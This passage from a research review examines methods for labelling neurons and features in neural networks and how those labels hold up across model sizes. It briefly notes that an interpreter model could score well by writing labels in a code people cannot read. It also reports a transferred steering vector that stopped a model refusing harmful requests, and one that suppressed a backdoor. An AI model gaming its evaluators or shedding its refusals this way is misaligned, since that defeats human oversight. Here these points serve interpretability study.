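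Some labels were too vague to test properly. For example, the label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The auditors suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in ordinary English.

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) warn that scores based on labels make it difficult to tell a poor label from a feature that is hard to interpret. Low scores on a large network would therefore not show that the interpreter had written poor labels.

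### When the simulator rewards the wrong labels

A high simulation score shows that a particular simulator can use a label, but not necessarily that a person can. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models as interpreter and simulator. If one model did both jobs, it could write labels in a code that people cannot read, or make the same mistake about a concept in both roles, and still score well.

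Fine-tuning the simulator adds to this danger. If the simulator learns to link an odd phrase with activations on punctuation, an interpreter trained on the highest-scoring labels will learn to use that phrase too.

Choi and colleagues checked for this by scoring their labels again with a larger Llama model, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The automatic labels still beat the human expert's on 65 of 100 neurons, down from 75 with the fine-tuned simulator, so their advantage does not seem to come entirely from that simulator's quirks. But both simulators were Llama models and could make some of the same errors. Having people predict activations from the labels would be a more direct check.

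### Functions with known definitions

All these tests are harder to interpret because nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron. Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 functions themselves and asking interpreters to describe them. Bills and colleagues had used the same idea with 19 artificial neuron puzzles.

Most of FIND's functions do arithmetic or edit strings of letters. The ones most like neurons take a word and return a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the word relates to a concept, such as plants or road transport. Some of these respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Other functions return facts but have a hidden exception. For example, one gives the capital of any country except those in South America.

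GPT-4, the strongest interpreter in the study, described the concept and fact functions under three conditions. It received the outputs for ten prepared inputs (two relevant and eight irrelevant), acted as an agent that chose its own inputs, or did both. A separate model then chose which of three examples matched each description, so guessing would score about 0.33.

| Type of function | Prepared inputs only | Agent only | Both |
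|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Facts | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The agent often started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Good exemplars solved much of this problem, but they came from lists people had made for each function. Someone labelling a real neuron has to search a large dataset for exemplars.

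The descriptions tended to be broadly right but wrong about details. For the road transport function, the agent got outputs of about 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but only 0.13 for "train". It still described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which normally include trains.

The results also depended on how strict the test was. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test, but when GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the functions exactly, it succeeded 23% of the time. Overall, the agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. Newer models would probably do better, but FIND contains only concepts and rules that people thought of, so a high score would be weaker evidence about neurons that respond to something unfamiliar.

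### Making new inputs from the label

Researchers can also test a label by generating new inputs from it and running them through the network. This checks whether the label contains enough information to produce inputs that activate the neuron.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied this test to biological neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain: V1, an early stage of visual processing, and V4, an intermediate one. Instead of showing monkeys more than a million images, they used "digital twins", artificial networks trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to an image. They tested each neuron in four steps:

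1. The digital twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the strongest responses.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then wrote a label based only on the captions.
3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, produced new images from the label.
4. A program rotated, resized and shifted each new image to find the version with the strongest predicted response.

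For 96.1% of the 205 V4 neurons, the predicted response to the best image was above the 95th percentile of responses to the photographs. When the researchers made the same adjustments to random photographs, 8.8% of neurons reached this level. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% for the best images and 0% for the adjusted random photographs. The figure for the 438 V1 neurons at the 95th percentile was also 96.1%.

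The researchers wrote separate labels for what suppressed a neuron. For 97.6% of the V4 neurons they tested, a generated image had a predicted response below the 5th percentile, compared with only 56.6% in V1. V1 neurons respond to properties such as the exact angle of an edge, which may be harder to describe in words or to reproduce with an image generator.

These results are impressive, but they come from digital twins rather than from monkeys looking at the generated images. The researchers also kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded nearly half of those recorded in V4. The 95th percentile is a fairly low bar, too. Of the 1.2 million photographs, 60,000 are above it, so a generated image could pass while activating the neuron much less than the exemplars did.

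With an artificial network, researchers can run the generated inputs through the network itself instead of the twin. But the test still measures something closer to precision than to recall. If a neuron responds to images generated from the label "dog faces", the test doesn't detect that it responds to cupcakes too. Image generators also add details that the label leaves out. Pictures generated from the label "grass" might often include animals, so the label could pass even for a neuron that responds only to grass near animals.

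### Intervening on the neuron

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only what activates a neuron. To find out whether the network uses the neuron to represent that concept, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates the method with a neuron whose label is "years":

1. Run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's activation.
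2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the saved one.
3. Check which year the network writes next.

If the neuron carries the year, the network should now write 2001. If it still writes 2024, it does not rely on that neuron for the year in this task.

The auditors ran tests of this kind on groups of GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. These labels covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, the auditors replaced the activations of some percentage of the neurons, chosen according to GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

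Choosing neurons by their labels generally worked no better than choosing them at random. Number neurons were an exception, but even for them, choosing by activations worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect. Although choosing by activations had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, its success shows that some neurons did matter for these concepts and that GPT-4's labels mostly did not identify them.

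The auditors found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the network's behaviour in the expected way. The labels could still be right about what activates the neurons, because a network may spread a concept across hundreds of neurons, and changing one would then make little difference. But someone who edits or deletes a neuron because of its label may see no effect.

OpenAI's ablation test intervenes on a neuron but doesn't test its role. A good score shows only that the simulated activations are accurate enough to replace the real ones. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which measures how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. They found that it could explain some features that input-based tests could not.

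How much testing a label needs depends on its purpose. Agreement with human labels supports only the claim that people would describe the same evidence similarly. A successful generation test shows that a neuron can respond to a concept. Finding every neuron that responds to faces requires labels with good recall across the whole range of activations. Anyone who wants to use labels to change a network's behaviour also needs to test them by intervening on the neurons, because a label can predict a neuron's activations well without describing what the neuron does in the network.

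## Are neurons in larger networks harder to label?

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, made an early guess that neurons become easier to label as networks improve, up to a point, and then harder again. Evan Hubinger described this guess in a 2019 forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Olah drew a curve of how interpretable networks are as they become more capable. It has four parts:

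1. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead.
3. Better models have crisper concepts. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older AlexNet.
4. Beyond roughly human-level performance, concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

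Hubinger suspected that the curve's final fall only reflects the limits of human readers, and that people with enough help from AI might avoid it. If the curve is right, the choice of small network matters a lot for the proposal, because an interpreter trained on a network from the second part of the curve would learn from neurons that represent unusually confused concepts.

### How seriously to take the curve

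Olah later said, in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 and meant it only as a vague intuition. He based it on a handful of impressions of image networks. He found a network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer very hard. Larger convolutional networks were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 was easier still.

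He listed several possible reasons for this pattern:

- **Weak models.** A network that cannot express the right concept uses a mixture of bad rules of thumb. This was the original idea.
- **Overfitting.** Networks trained on easy datasets may memorise particular examples, which makes their features harder to interpret. ImageNet is a harder dataset, so the improvement may have come from the data.
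- **Superposition.** The later networks may, for some reason, store fewer features in shared neurons.
- **Peculiarities of vision.** The pattern may hold only for image networks, or only for the ones he studied.

Olah suspected a mix of these, partly because they can interact. Overfitted features detect very specific cases, so they are rarely active, which lets them share neurons with little interference.

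Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve applies to language. Tiny image networks are hard to understand, but one-layer language models are easier to understand than large ones. The post's author replied that the curve could still hold if one-layer models belong to its first part and current large models to its second. This reply is hard to test because almost any result would fit the curve unless there is a way to place a network on it in advance. Olah thought superposition was the main influence on language models, whose features tend to be active on far fewer inputs than those of image networks.

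A commenter suggested measuring how much of a network's ability people can understand in total, rather than as a proportion. People may understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. In larger models, the total could grow while the proportion falls.

### Image networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find neurons in larger image networks easier to understand. For each neuron, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images they thought activated it more. The test did not use labels. The researchers sampled 84 neurons from each of nine networks, and 30 people judged each neuron.

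People chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the size of the network made little difference. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. The smallest and oldest network, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), was at least as easy to understand as the others, while two of the newest designs were slightly harder. The improvement Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 therefore does not seem to have continued, although the study did not include AlexNet.

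The 80% figure applies only to extreme activations, because the two new images were among those that activated the neuron most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method. Accuracy dropped sharply with images from around the 99th percentile of activations, and it dropped further at the 95th and 85th. Neurons that were easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

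This weakens the finding that size makes no difference. The original test may have been too easy to reveal differences between networks, and the harder version covered only two networks of similar design, which cannot show whether size matters. The one hint of a decline came when the example images were synthetic, optimised to activate the neuron. People did worse with these images overall, and worst on the more accurate networks.

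### Language models

OpenAI's 2023 study found that simulation scores clearly decline as the subject network grows. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet". OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, which would lower the average for larger networks because they usually have more layers.

Commenters on *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum post about the study, disagreed about whether a larger network makes each neuron harder to explain or only adds more neurons. One argued that a smarter system uses more sophisticated methods, which take more intelligence to analyse. Another replied with a toy example in which every neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons from the layer below. In that example, a neuron in layer 32 is no harder to explain than one in layer 6 for someone who already understands all the layers beneath it.

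But an interpreter that works from exemplars doesn't have that understanding, so it has to describe each neuron in terms of the original text. In the toy example, a neuron in layer 6 can depend on up to 2⁶ = 64 inputs, and one in layer 32 on up to 2³², or about 4 billion. This could make scores fall with depth, but the measurements don't consistently show a fall.

| Subject network | What was measured | Change in later layers |
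|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Simulation score | Falls |
| BERT (features, not neurons) | Response to text generated from the label | Falls |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Simulation score | Falls from layer 1 to layer 11, then rises |
| Two image networks trained with CLIP's method | People's choices between images | Rises |
| The other seven image networks | People's choices between images | Mostly no clear change |

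Choi and colleagues, who reported the Llama result, found the same pattern with three different interpreters. But they used the same fine-tuned simulator each time, so the pattern could partly reflect which layers it simulates well.

Their scores were also much higher than OpenAI's. In most layers of GPT-2 XL, the most common scores were close to 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has more than five times as many weights, they were close to or above 0.5. These results seem to contradict OpenAI's finding, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

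| | Bills and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject network | GPT-2 XL: 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 8 billion weights, 32 layers |
| Source of exemplars | Text like the network's training data | Chatbot conversations and web text |
| How the prompt showed activations | A number beside each token | Highlighting on the most active tokens |
| Candidate labels per set of exemplars | 1 | 25, with the simulator choosing the best |
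| Simulator | Prompted GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |

Several of these differences raised Choi and colleagues' scores. The prompt format cannot explain the whole gap, since their labels beat OpenAI's average even with OpenAI's format. Besides being larger, Llama has fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and uses a different activation function, which OpenAI found can affect scores. If more layers make neurons harder to label, Llama may be the easier network despite its size.

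### Comparing networks from the same family

A fairer comparison uses networks that differ mainly in size. Wang, Di and colleagues (*Learning Towards Emergence*, 2025) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They hoped to improve small networks by suppressing monosemantic neurons, which respond to just one thing, so they wanted to know whether larger networks have fewer of them.

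They scored each activation z by its distance from the neuron's mean activation z̄:

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here S² is the variance of the neuron's activations. The researchers took 1,000 random neurons from each network and ran the network on texts sorted into categories, for example by language. For each neuron, they found the category with the highest average score. They compared the scores in that category with the scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

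Both the average score and the statistic fell as the networks grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons in larger networks are less monosemantic. However, their method can only recognise concepts that match their categories. Suppose the texts are divided equally among nine languages, and a neuron outputs 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. Three invented neurons would get these results:

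| The neuron activates on | Average score in its best category | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All French text | 8 | 0.89 |
| One topic that makes up a tenth of the French text | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| Chemistry, equally common in every language | 1 | 0 |

All three neurons respond to exactly one concept, but only the first scores high on both measures. The decline could therefore mean that neurons in larger networks mix more concepts. It could also mean that they respond to single concepts that are narrower than the categories or cut across them, in which case an interpreter could still label them well.

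*Sparse Transformer* reports tests of actual labels, in which scores rose with network size. For ordinary networks with the width setting at 1, 4 and 32, predictions made from the labels had accuracies of 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667, against 0.5 for guessing. The gains are small, accuracy was low to begin with, and each figure comes from only 100 neurons.

Making a layer wider may have a different effect from enlarging a whole network. Extra neurons give existing features more room, but a larger network may also learn more features. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a study of toy models in which adding neurons to each layer made the neurons less polysemantic. It also cites two groups with conflicting findings. One found that reducing monosemanticity improves a network's performance, and the other that monosemanticity increases with a network's capacity. The survey calls the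 question unsettled.

Some claims that interpretability improves with scale are based on the finding that larger sparse autoencoders find more and finer features. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, such studies enlarge the autoencoder but not the network under study.

### More clear neurons, but a smaller share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied the widest range of network sizes in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. The language models had about 100 million to 30 billion weights, and the image networks had about 80 million to 5 billion. The results suggest that larger networks contain both neurons that are clearer and neurons that are more mixed.

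The researchers ran pairs of separately trained networks on the same inputs and looked for neurons that behaved alike. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N roughly as

R = cN^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7.

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the proportion of its neurons that are matched is about 40% of the proportion in the smaller network.

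The matched neurons also became more selective as networks grew, while the rest did not. For language models, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron's output favours a few tokens. In Pythia, this measure rose with network size for matched neurons, while for unmatched neurons it fell and stayed near zero. For image networks, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether these had a single coherent theme. The share with a single theme rose with network size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

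To explain this, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited budget for giving features their own neurons. It divides the budget so as to maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN.

Here r is a feature's rank in importance, wᵣ is its importance, sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron captures it, and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, the benefit of making a feature cleaner shrinks as it gets cleaner. If importance falls with rank as r^(−β), with β > 1, the number of features with clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network. The less important features share the remaining neurons. The measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes but does not show that a network of any size has more features than neurons.

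The difference between matched and unmatched neurons can matter a lot for labeling. In one experiment, the researchers compared a neuron of each kind from the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia network, both of which activate on JavaScript code. They used each neuron's activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. The matched neuron's F1 score was 0.98, while the unmatched neuron's was 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection. The unmatched neuron seems to respond to web programming more broadly, so "JavaScript" would be a poor label for it, though an excellent one for the matched neuron.

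This could reconcile some of the conflicting results. Researchers who look for clear neurons, as Olah did, will find more of them in a larger network, while those who sample neurons at random, as Wang and colleagues did, will find a smaller proportion of clear ones. Choi and colleagues' scores for Llama also fit this explanation, because in some layers the scores formed two separate peaks instead of one. But Dravid and colleagues didn't write or score labels, and their measure for language models concerns the tokens a neuron promotes, not the text that activates it. An unmatched neuron could also be clear but have no counterpart in the other network.

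### Mixed concepts or missing words?

A neuron's label can score low because the neuron mixes several concepts, or because it responds to a single concept that the interpreter cannot name. OpenAI mentions both possibilities. To help with the first problem, a stronger interpreter must separate the concepts and list them all, but separating concepts won't help with the second.

Most of the evidence points to mixing. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe and found some that scored far higher than the layer's neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, limiting how many units could be active at once made labels from the same interpreter, GPT-4o-mini, much more accurate, so it could evidently describe much of what the sparse network had learned. But the sparse network may have learned different concepts from the ordinary one, so this comparison doesn't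 isolate the effect of mixing.

Liu and colleagues also got higher scores by separating a neuron's meanings before labelling them, which suggests that mixed meanings were part of the problem. They note that the grouping may depend on which activations they sampled, and that the extra computation may limit the method's use on very large models.

These methods would mostly miss concepts without names. The search for directions in GPT-2 XL repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit GPT-4's label, so it could only find concepts that GPT-4 could describe. Zimmermann and colleagues' test is more useful here because people can match images without naming what the images have in common. If people can reliably match a neuron's images but no label predicts its activations, the neuron has a recognisable pattern that the interpreter has failed to describe.

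## Do small and large networks learn the same concepts?

Small and large networks seem to share many common concepts, but even two networks of the same size have few matching neurons. Studies that compare different sizes usually don't report how many of the large network's concepts the small one lacks, so that number is still unclear. It matters for the proposal because people labelling the small network would never come across those concepts.

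### The arguments for and against universality

Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features. The main argument for it is that networks trained on the same data and task benefit from making the same distinctions. For example, any network that predicts the next word does better if it can tell French from English. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reason in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that a feature that helps one network represent a dataset will probably help others too.

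The natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI alignment research, holds that the structure of the world leads a wide range of systems, including people, to use the same concepts. If that is right, people should already have words for most of a large network's concepts.

Networks of different sizes learn to behave in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 training checkpoints from language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. All the models went through the same phases, in which their predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. This is only weak evidence that they learn the same concepts, because two networks can behave alike while working differently inside.

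The argument against universality is that the distinctions worth storing depend on a network's capacity. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed concept "A or B". By the same reasoning, a network with four neurons could give each situation its own neuron and make no errors, so it would not need "A or B".

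Real models show hints of this. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) examines how Google's Gemma models represent Serbian sentences. As the models get larger, their representations of a sentence and its paraphrase become slightly less similar. The paper suggests this is because larger models have finer features, which separate paraphrases that smaller models treat as the same, but it did not test this directly.

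Each argument could be right about some concepts. Networks of every size might learn the most useful distinctions, while only large networks learn the rest. Most of a small network's concepts would then also appear in a large one, but the large one would have many that the small one lacks.

### Three ways to measure it

Researchers test universality in three main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

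1. They compare whole layers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences with another network's. A related method, SVCCA, finds the main directions of variation in each layer and measures how closely they can be made to correlate.
2. They fit a linear map, a matrix that converts one network's activations into the other's. This is more demanding because the map has to show where each direction in one network lies in the other.
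3. They match individual neurons or features one to one, usually by checking whether both are active on the same inputs.

Two layers can be identical by the first measure and still have no matching neurons. In this invented example, each network has two neurons.

| Input | Activations in network 1 | Activations in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Computer code | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
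| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The distance between French text and computer code is 1.41 in both networks, and each is at distance 1 from "neither", so RSA gives a perfect score. A linear map also works perfectly, because network 2's activations are network 1's rotated by 45 degrees. But the right neuron labels for network 1 would be wrong for network 2, because network 1 has one neuron for French and one for code, while network 2 has one neuron that responds to both and another that responds to them in opposite directions.

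The mismatch gets worse with more neurons. If a rotation spreads n independent concepts with equal variance evenly over n neurons, the correlation between any neuron and any concept has magnitude 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that the residual streams of separately trained small language models differ by what is essentially a random rotation. A single matrix for each pair of models, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to transfer sparse autoencoder features from one model to the other. The largest model had only 70 million weights, so the result may not extend to much larger ones.

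### Broad dimensions in 162 image networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared concepts in 162 image networks. Their method starts with the similarity of whole layers and ends with one-to-one matching:

1. They ran each network on 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and recorded the activations just before the output layer.
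2. They calculated how similar these activations were for every pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension groups photographs that the network represents in a similar way, such as pictures of animals or food.
3. They paired each network's dimensions one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its partners, adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match everywhere.

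The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network gave a typical score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below the level a perfectly shared one could reach.

A network's size was almost unrelated to its average universality score (r = 0.08, p = 0.31) and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores between networks. This result does not support the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Mahner and colleagues cite work suggesting that some earlier evidence for that idea was misleading, because making networks wider or deeper can inflate measures of similarity.

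However, the result doesn't show that small and large networks learn the same concepts. Each score is an average over all the other networks, large and small. The analysis also gives every network 50 dimensions, which leaves little room for any extra concepts a large network has.

The concepts that recur across networks tend to be ones that people recognise, which is encouraging for human labelling. Crowd workers who looked at the top 64 photographs for a sample of dimensions found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. However, the less universal dimensions accounted for about as much of each network's similarity structure, so an interpreter that could label only the shared concepts would miss much of that structure.

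### Carrying a direction from a small network to a large one

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) tested a linear map between two Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They theorize that networks trained on the same data draw on one universal set of features and each store a compressed version of it. If so, a linear map should be able to translate between these versions.

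They ran both models on 10 million tokens of text and fitted a map from the small model's layer-20 activations to the large model's. The method is much the same as for the pre-trained projection between Llama models, except that this map also adds a constant, making it affine.

To test the map, the researchers used steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They found most of these vectors by taking the small model's average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting its average on prompts that do not. They then used the map to convert the vectors and added the results to the large model's activations. For three simple behaviours, including mentioning dogs, they instead looked up sparse autoencoder features of the small model on Neuronpedia and used a second linear map to turn these into vectors for the large model.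 When steered towards dogs, the large model continued an unrelated passage with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!"

They also compared the transferred vectors with vectors found in the large model itself. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as narcissism and moral views, they measured how strongly the steered model preferred one answer to the other. The correlation between the results for the two kinds of vector ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 and averaged 0.88. A transferred vector for making the model stop refusing harmful requests worked about as well as the large model's own.

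This is good evidence that some directions carry over, although the correlations may exaggerate how well. The same model answered the same questions in both conditions, so its answers would probably correlate somewhat even if the vectors had little effect. A random vector would be a useful control. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps, and that nobody knows whether the method would work between models with 100 million and 70 billion weights.

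A linear map from Gemma-2-2B's activations to Gemma-2-9B's also cannot reach the whole of the larger model's activation space. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584. A linear map cannot add dimensions, so its outputs span at most 2,304 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,280 (36% of the total) out of reach. Those dimensions may contain little of importance, but if the large model has concepts that the small one lacks, successful steering with the small model's vectors won't reveal them.

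Bello and colleagues also give more direct evidence that the two models share features. They took a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each model and used a linear map to predict the small model's feature directions from the large model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices.

This check is less convincing than it sounds, because it matches the two autoencoders' features by their position in each list, and that order is arbitrary. If each feature direction has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the small model's directions have a combined size of √16,384 = 128. Even if the two lists were unrelated, the fit would account for about 3,584/16,384 = 22% of the variation by chance, leaving an error of 128 × √0.78 ≈ 113, which is almost the same as the reported error. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

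*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends the idea of a shared space to several families of models. It describes a single sparse autoencoder for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, each connected to the shared space by its own adapter. The autoencoder failed to reproduce only 13% to 15% of the variation in that space, and 11% for OLMo, which was added later without retraining the autoencoder. These figures exclude anything the adapters lose before the activations reach the shared space, and concepts found in only one model would be most likely to disappear at that step.

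### Neurons shared by networks of the same size

One-to-one matching works much less well for neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They chose such similar networks to get a rough upper limit on how many neurons would match between networks that differ more, for example in size.

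They ran the networks on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other networks. Some correlations will be high by chance when there are so many neurons to choose from, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation = average best correlation − average best correlation after a random rotation

The rotation mixes the neurons in each layer of the other network, so a high excess correlation means the networks share this particular neuron, not just the information in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is clearly right.

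Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) met this standard. The share was the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma in the previous token.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search in GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens and found that 5.7% of neurons were universal three-quarters of the way through training. The figure was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. They also report that deleting the universal neurons disrupted the model's predictions much more than deleting all the others, even though the others made up about 94% of the total. Deleting the universal neurons in the first layer had an especially large effect.

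These results rule out the simplest version of the proposal, in which a large network's neurons are copies of a small network's, so the same labels apply. They are less of a problem for an interpreter that works from exemplars, because it doesn't require matching neurons.

### Features match better than neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared features and neurons across two one-layer language models, each with 512 neurons, that differed only in their random seed. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on each network and found the closest match in the second network for every feature in the first. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The researchers suggest that low feature correlations may reflect real differences between the networks, or differences in how the two autoencoders divided up similar concepts.

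Two features with a correlation of 0.72 can still differ greatly in meaning. Suppose one feature is active on all French text and its best match is active on only half of that text. If both features are either on or off and French text is rare, their correlation is about √½ ≈ 0.71. The label "French" would fit the first feature but be too broad for the second.

Features also seem to carry over between networks with different designs. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features were similar in a transformer and in Mamba, a language model with a different internal design. It did not compare networks of different sizes.

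### The claim that features match almost one to one

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should require AI companies to release a small "analog" of each of their most advanced models, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. Outside researchers could then study the analog and apply what they learned to the original. If the analog's features matched the original's, it would also be an ideal small network for people to label.

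They write that sparse autoencoders have found thousands of features shared by language models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, "establishing a near one-to-one mapping between scales". They cite *Towards Monosemanticity* for this.

That study does not support the claim, because it compared two one-layer networks of the same size. Bricken and colleagues described their result as "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". The features were also far from matching one-to-one. For half of them, the best correlation was below 0.72, and several features in one network could share the same match in the other.

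Upadhyay and colleagues have better evidence for the much weaker claim that a chosen direction can carry over from a small network to a larger one. They cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights that contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. A steering vector that suppressed the backdoor in this model also worked in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, after a small auxiliary network translated it. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. The Gemma experiments also support this claim, but neither result shows that every feature has a match.

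An analog might plausibly match its original more closely than two separately trained networks match each other, because it would learn partly by imitating the original's outputs. Someone would need to test this by matching features between the two networks.

### Comparing features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared features in two networks of different sizes, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using existing sparse autoencoders for several layers of each. For each pair of layers, they matched the two most correlated features, one from each model, then repeated this with the remaining features until every feature in the smaller dictionary had a match. They then used SVCCA and RSA to measure how similarly the paired features were arranged in the two models.

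| Measure | Highest score | Typical score in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| RSA | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Average correlation of paired features | 0.70 | 0.60 |

These similarities are not due to chance, since the average SVCCA score for random pairs of features was never above 0.034. Excluding features for things like punctuation raised the highest average correlation to 0.74.

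The models appear strongly similar under SVCCA but much less so under RSA. The measures also differ on where the models are most alike. The highest average correlation was between layer 22 of the small model and layer 39 of the large one, but layer 39's average SVCCA score was only 0.37.

Son and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that practitioners can build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. Many features could match poorly even with an average correlation of 0.60, and the study did not test any tools. The difference in size is also small compared with what the proposal requires. In *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a 2023 course project that compared models of three sizes, features correlated more strongly when the models were closer in size. If that pattern holds more widely, a hundredfold difference would produce worse matches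 than a fourfold one.

### How many features have no match?

A high average correlation over matched features gives no information about features without a match. Suppose a small network has 4,000 features, a large one has 16,000, and each feature in the small network matches a different feature in the large one with a correlation of 0.9. The average correlation is 0.9, but 12,000 of the large network's features (75%) have no match, so the small network's labels don't cover them.

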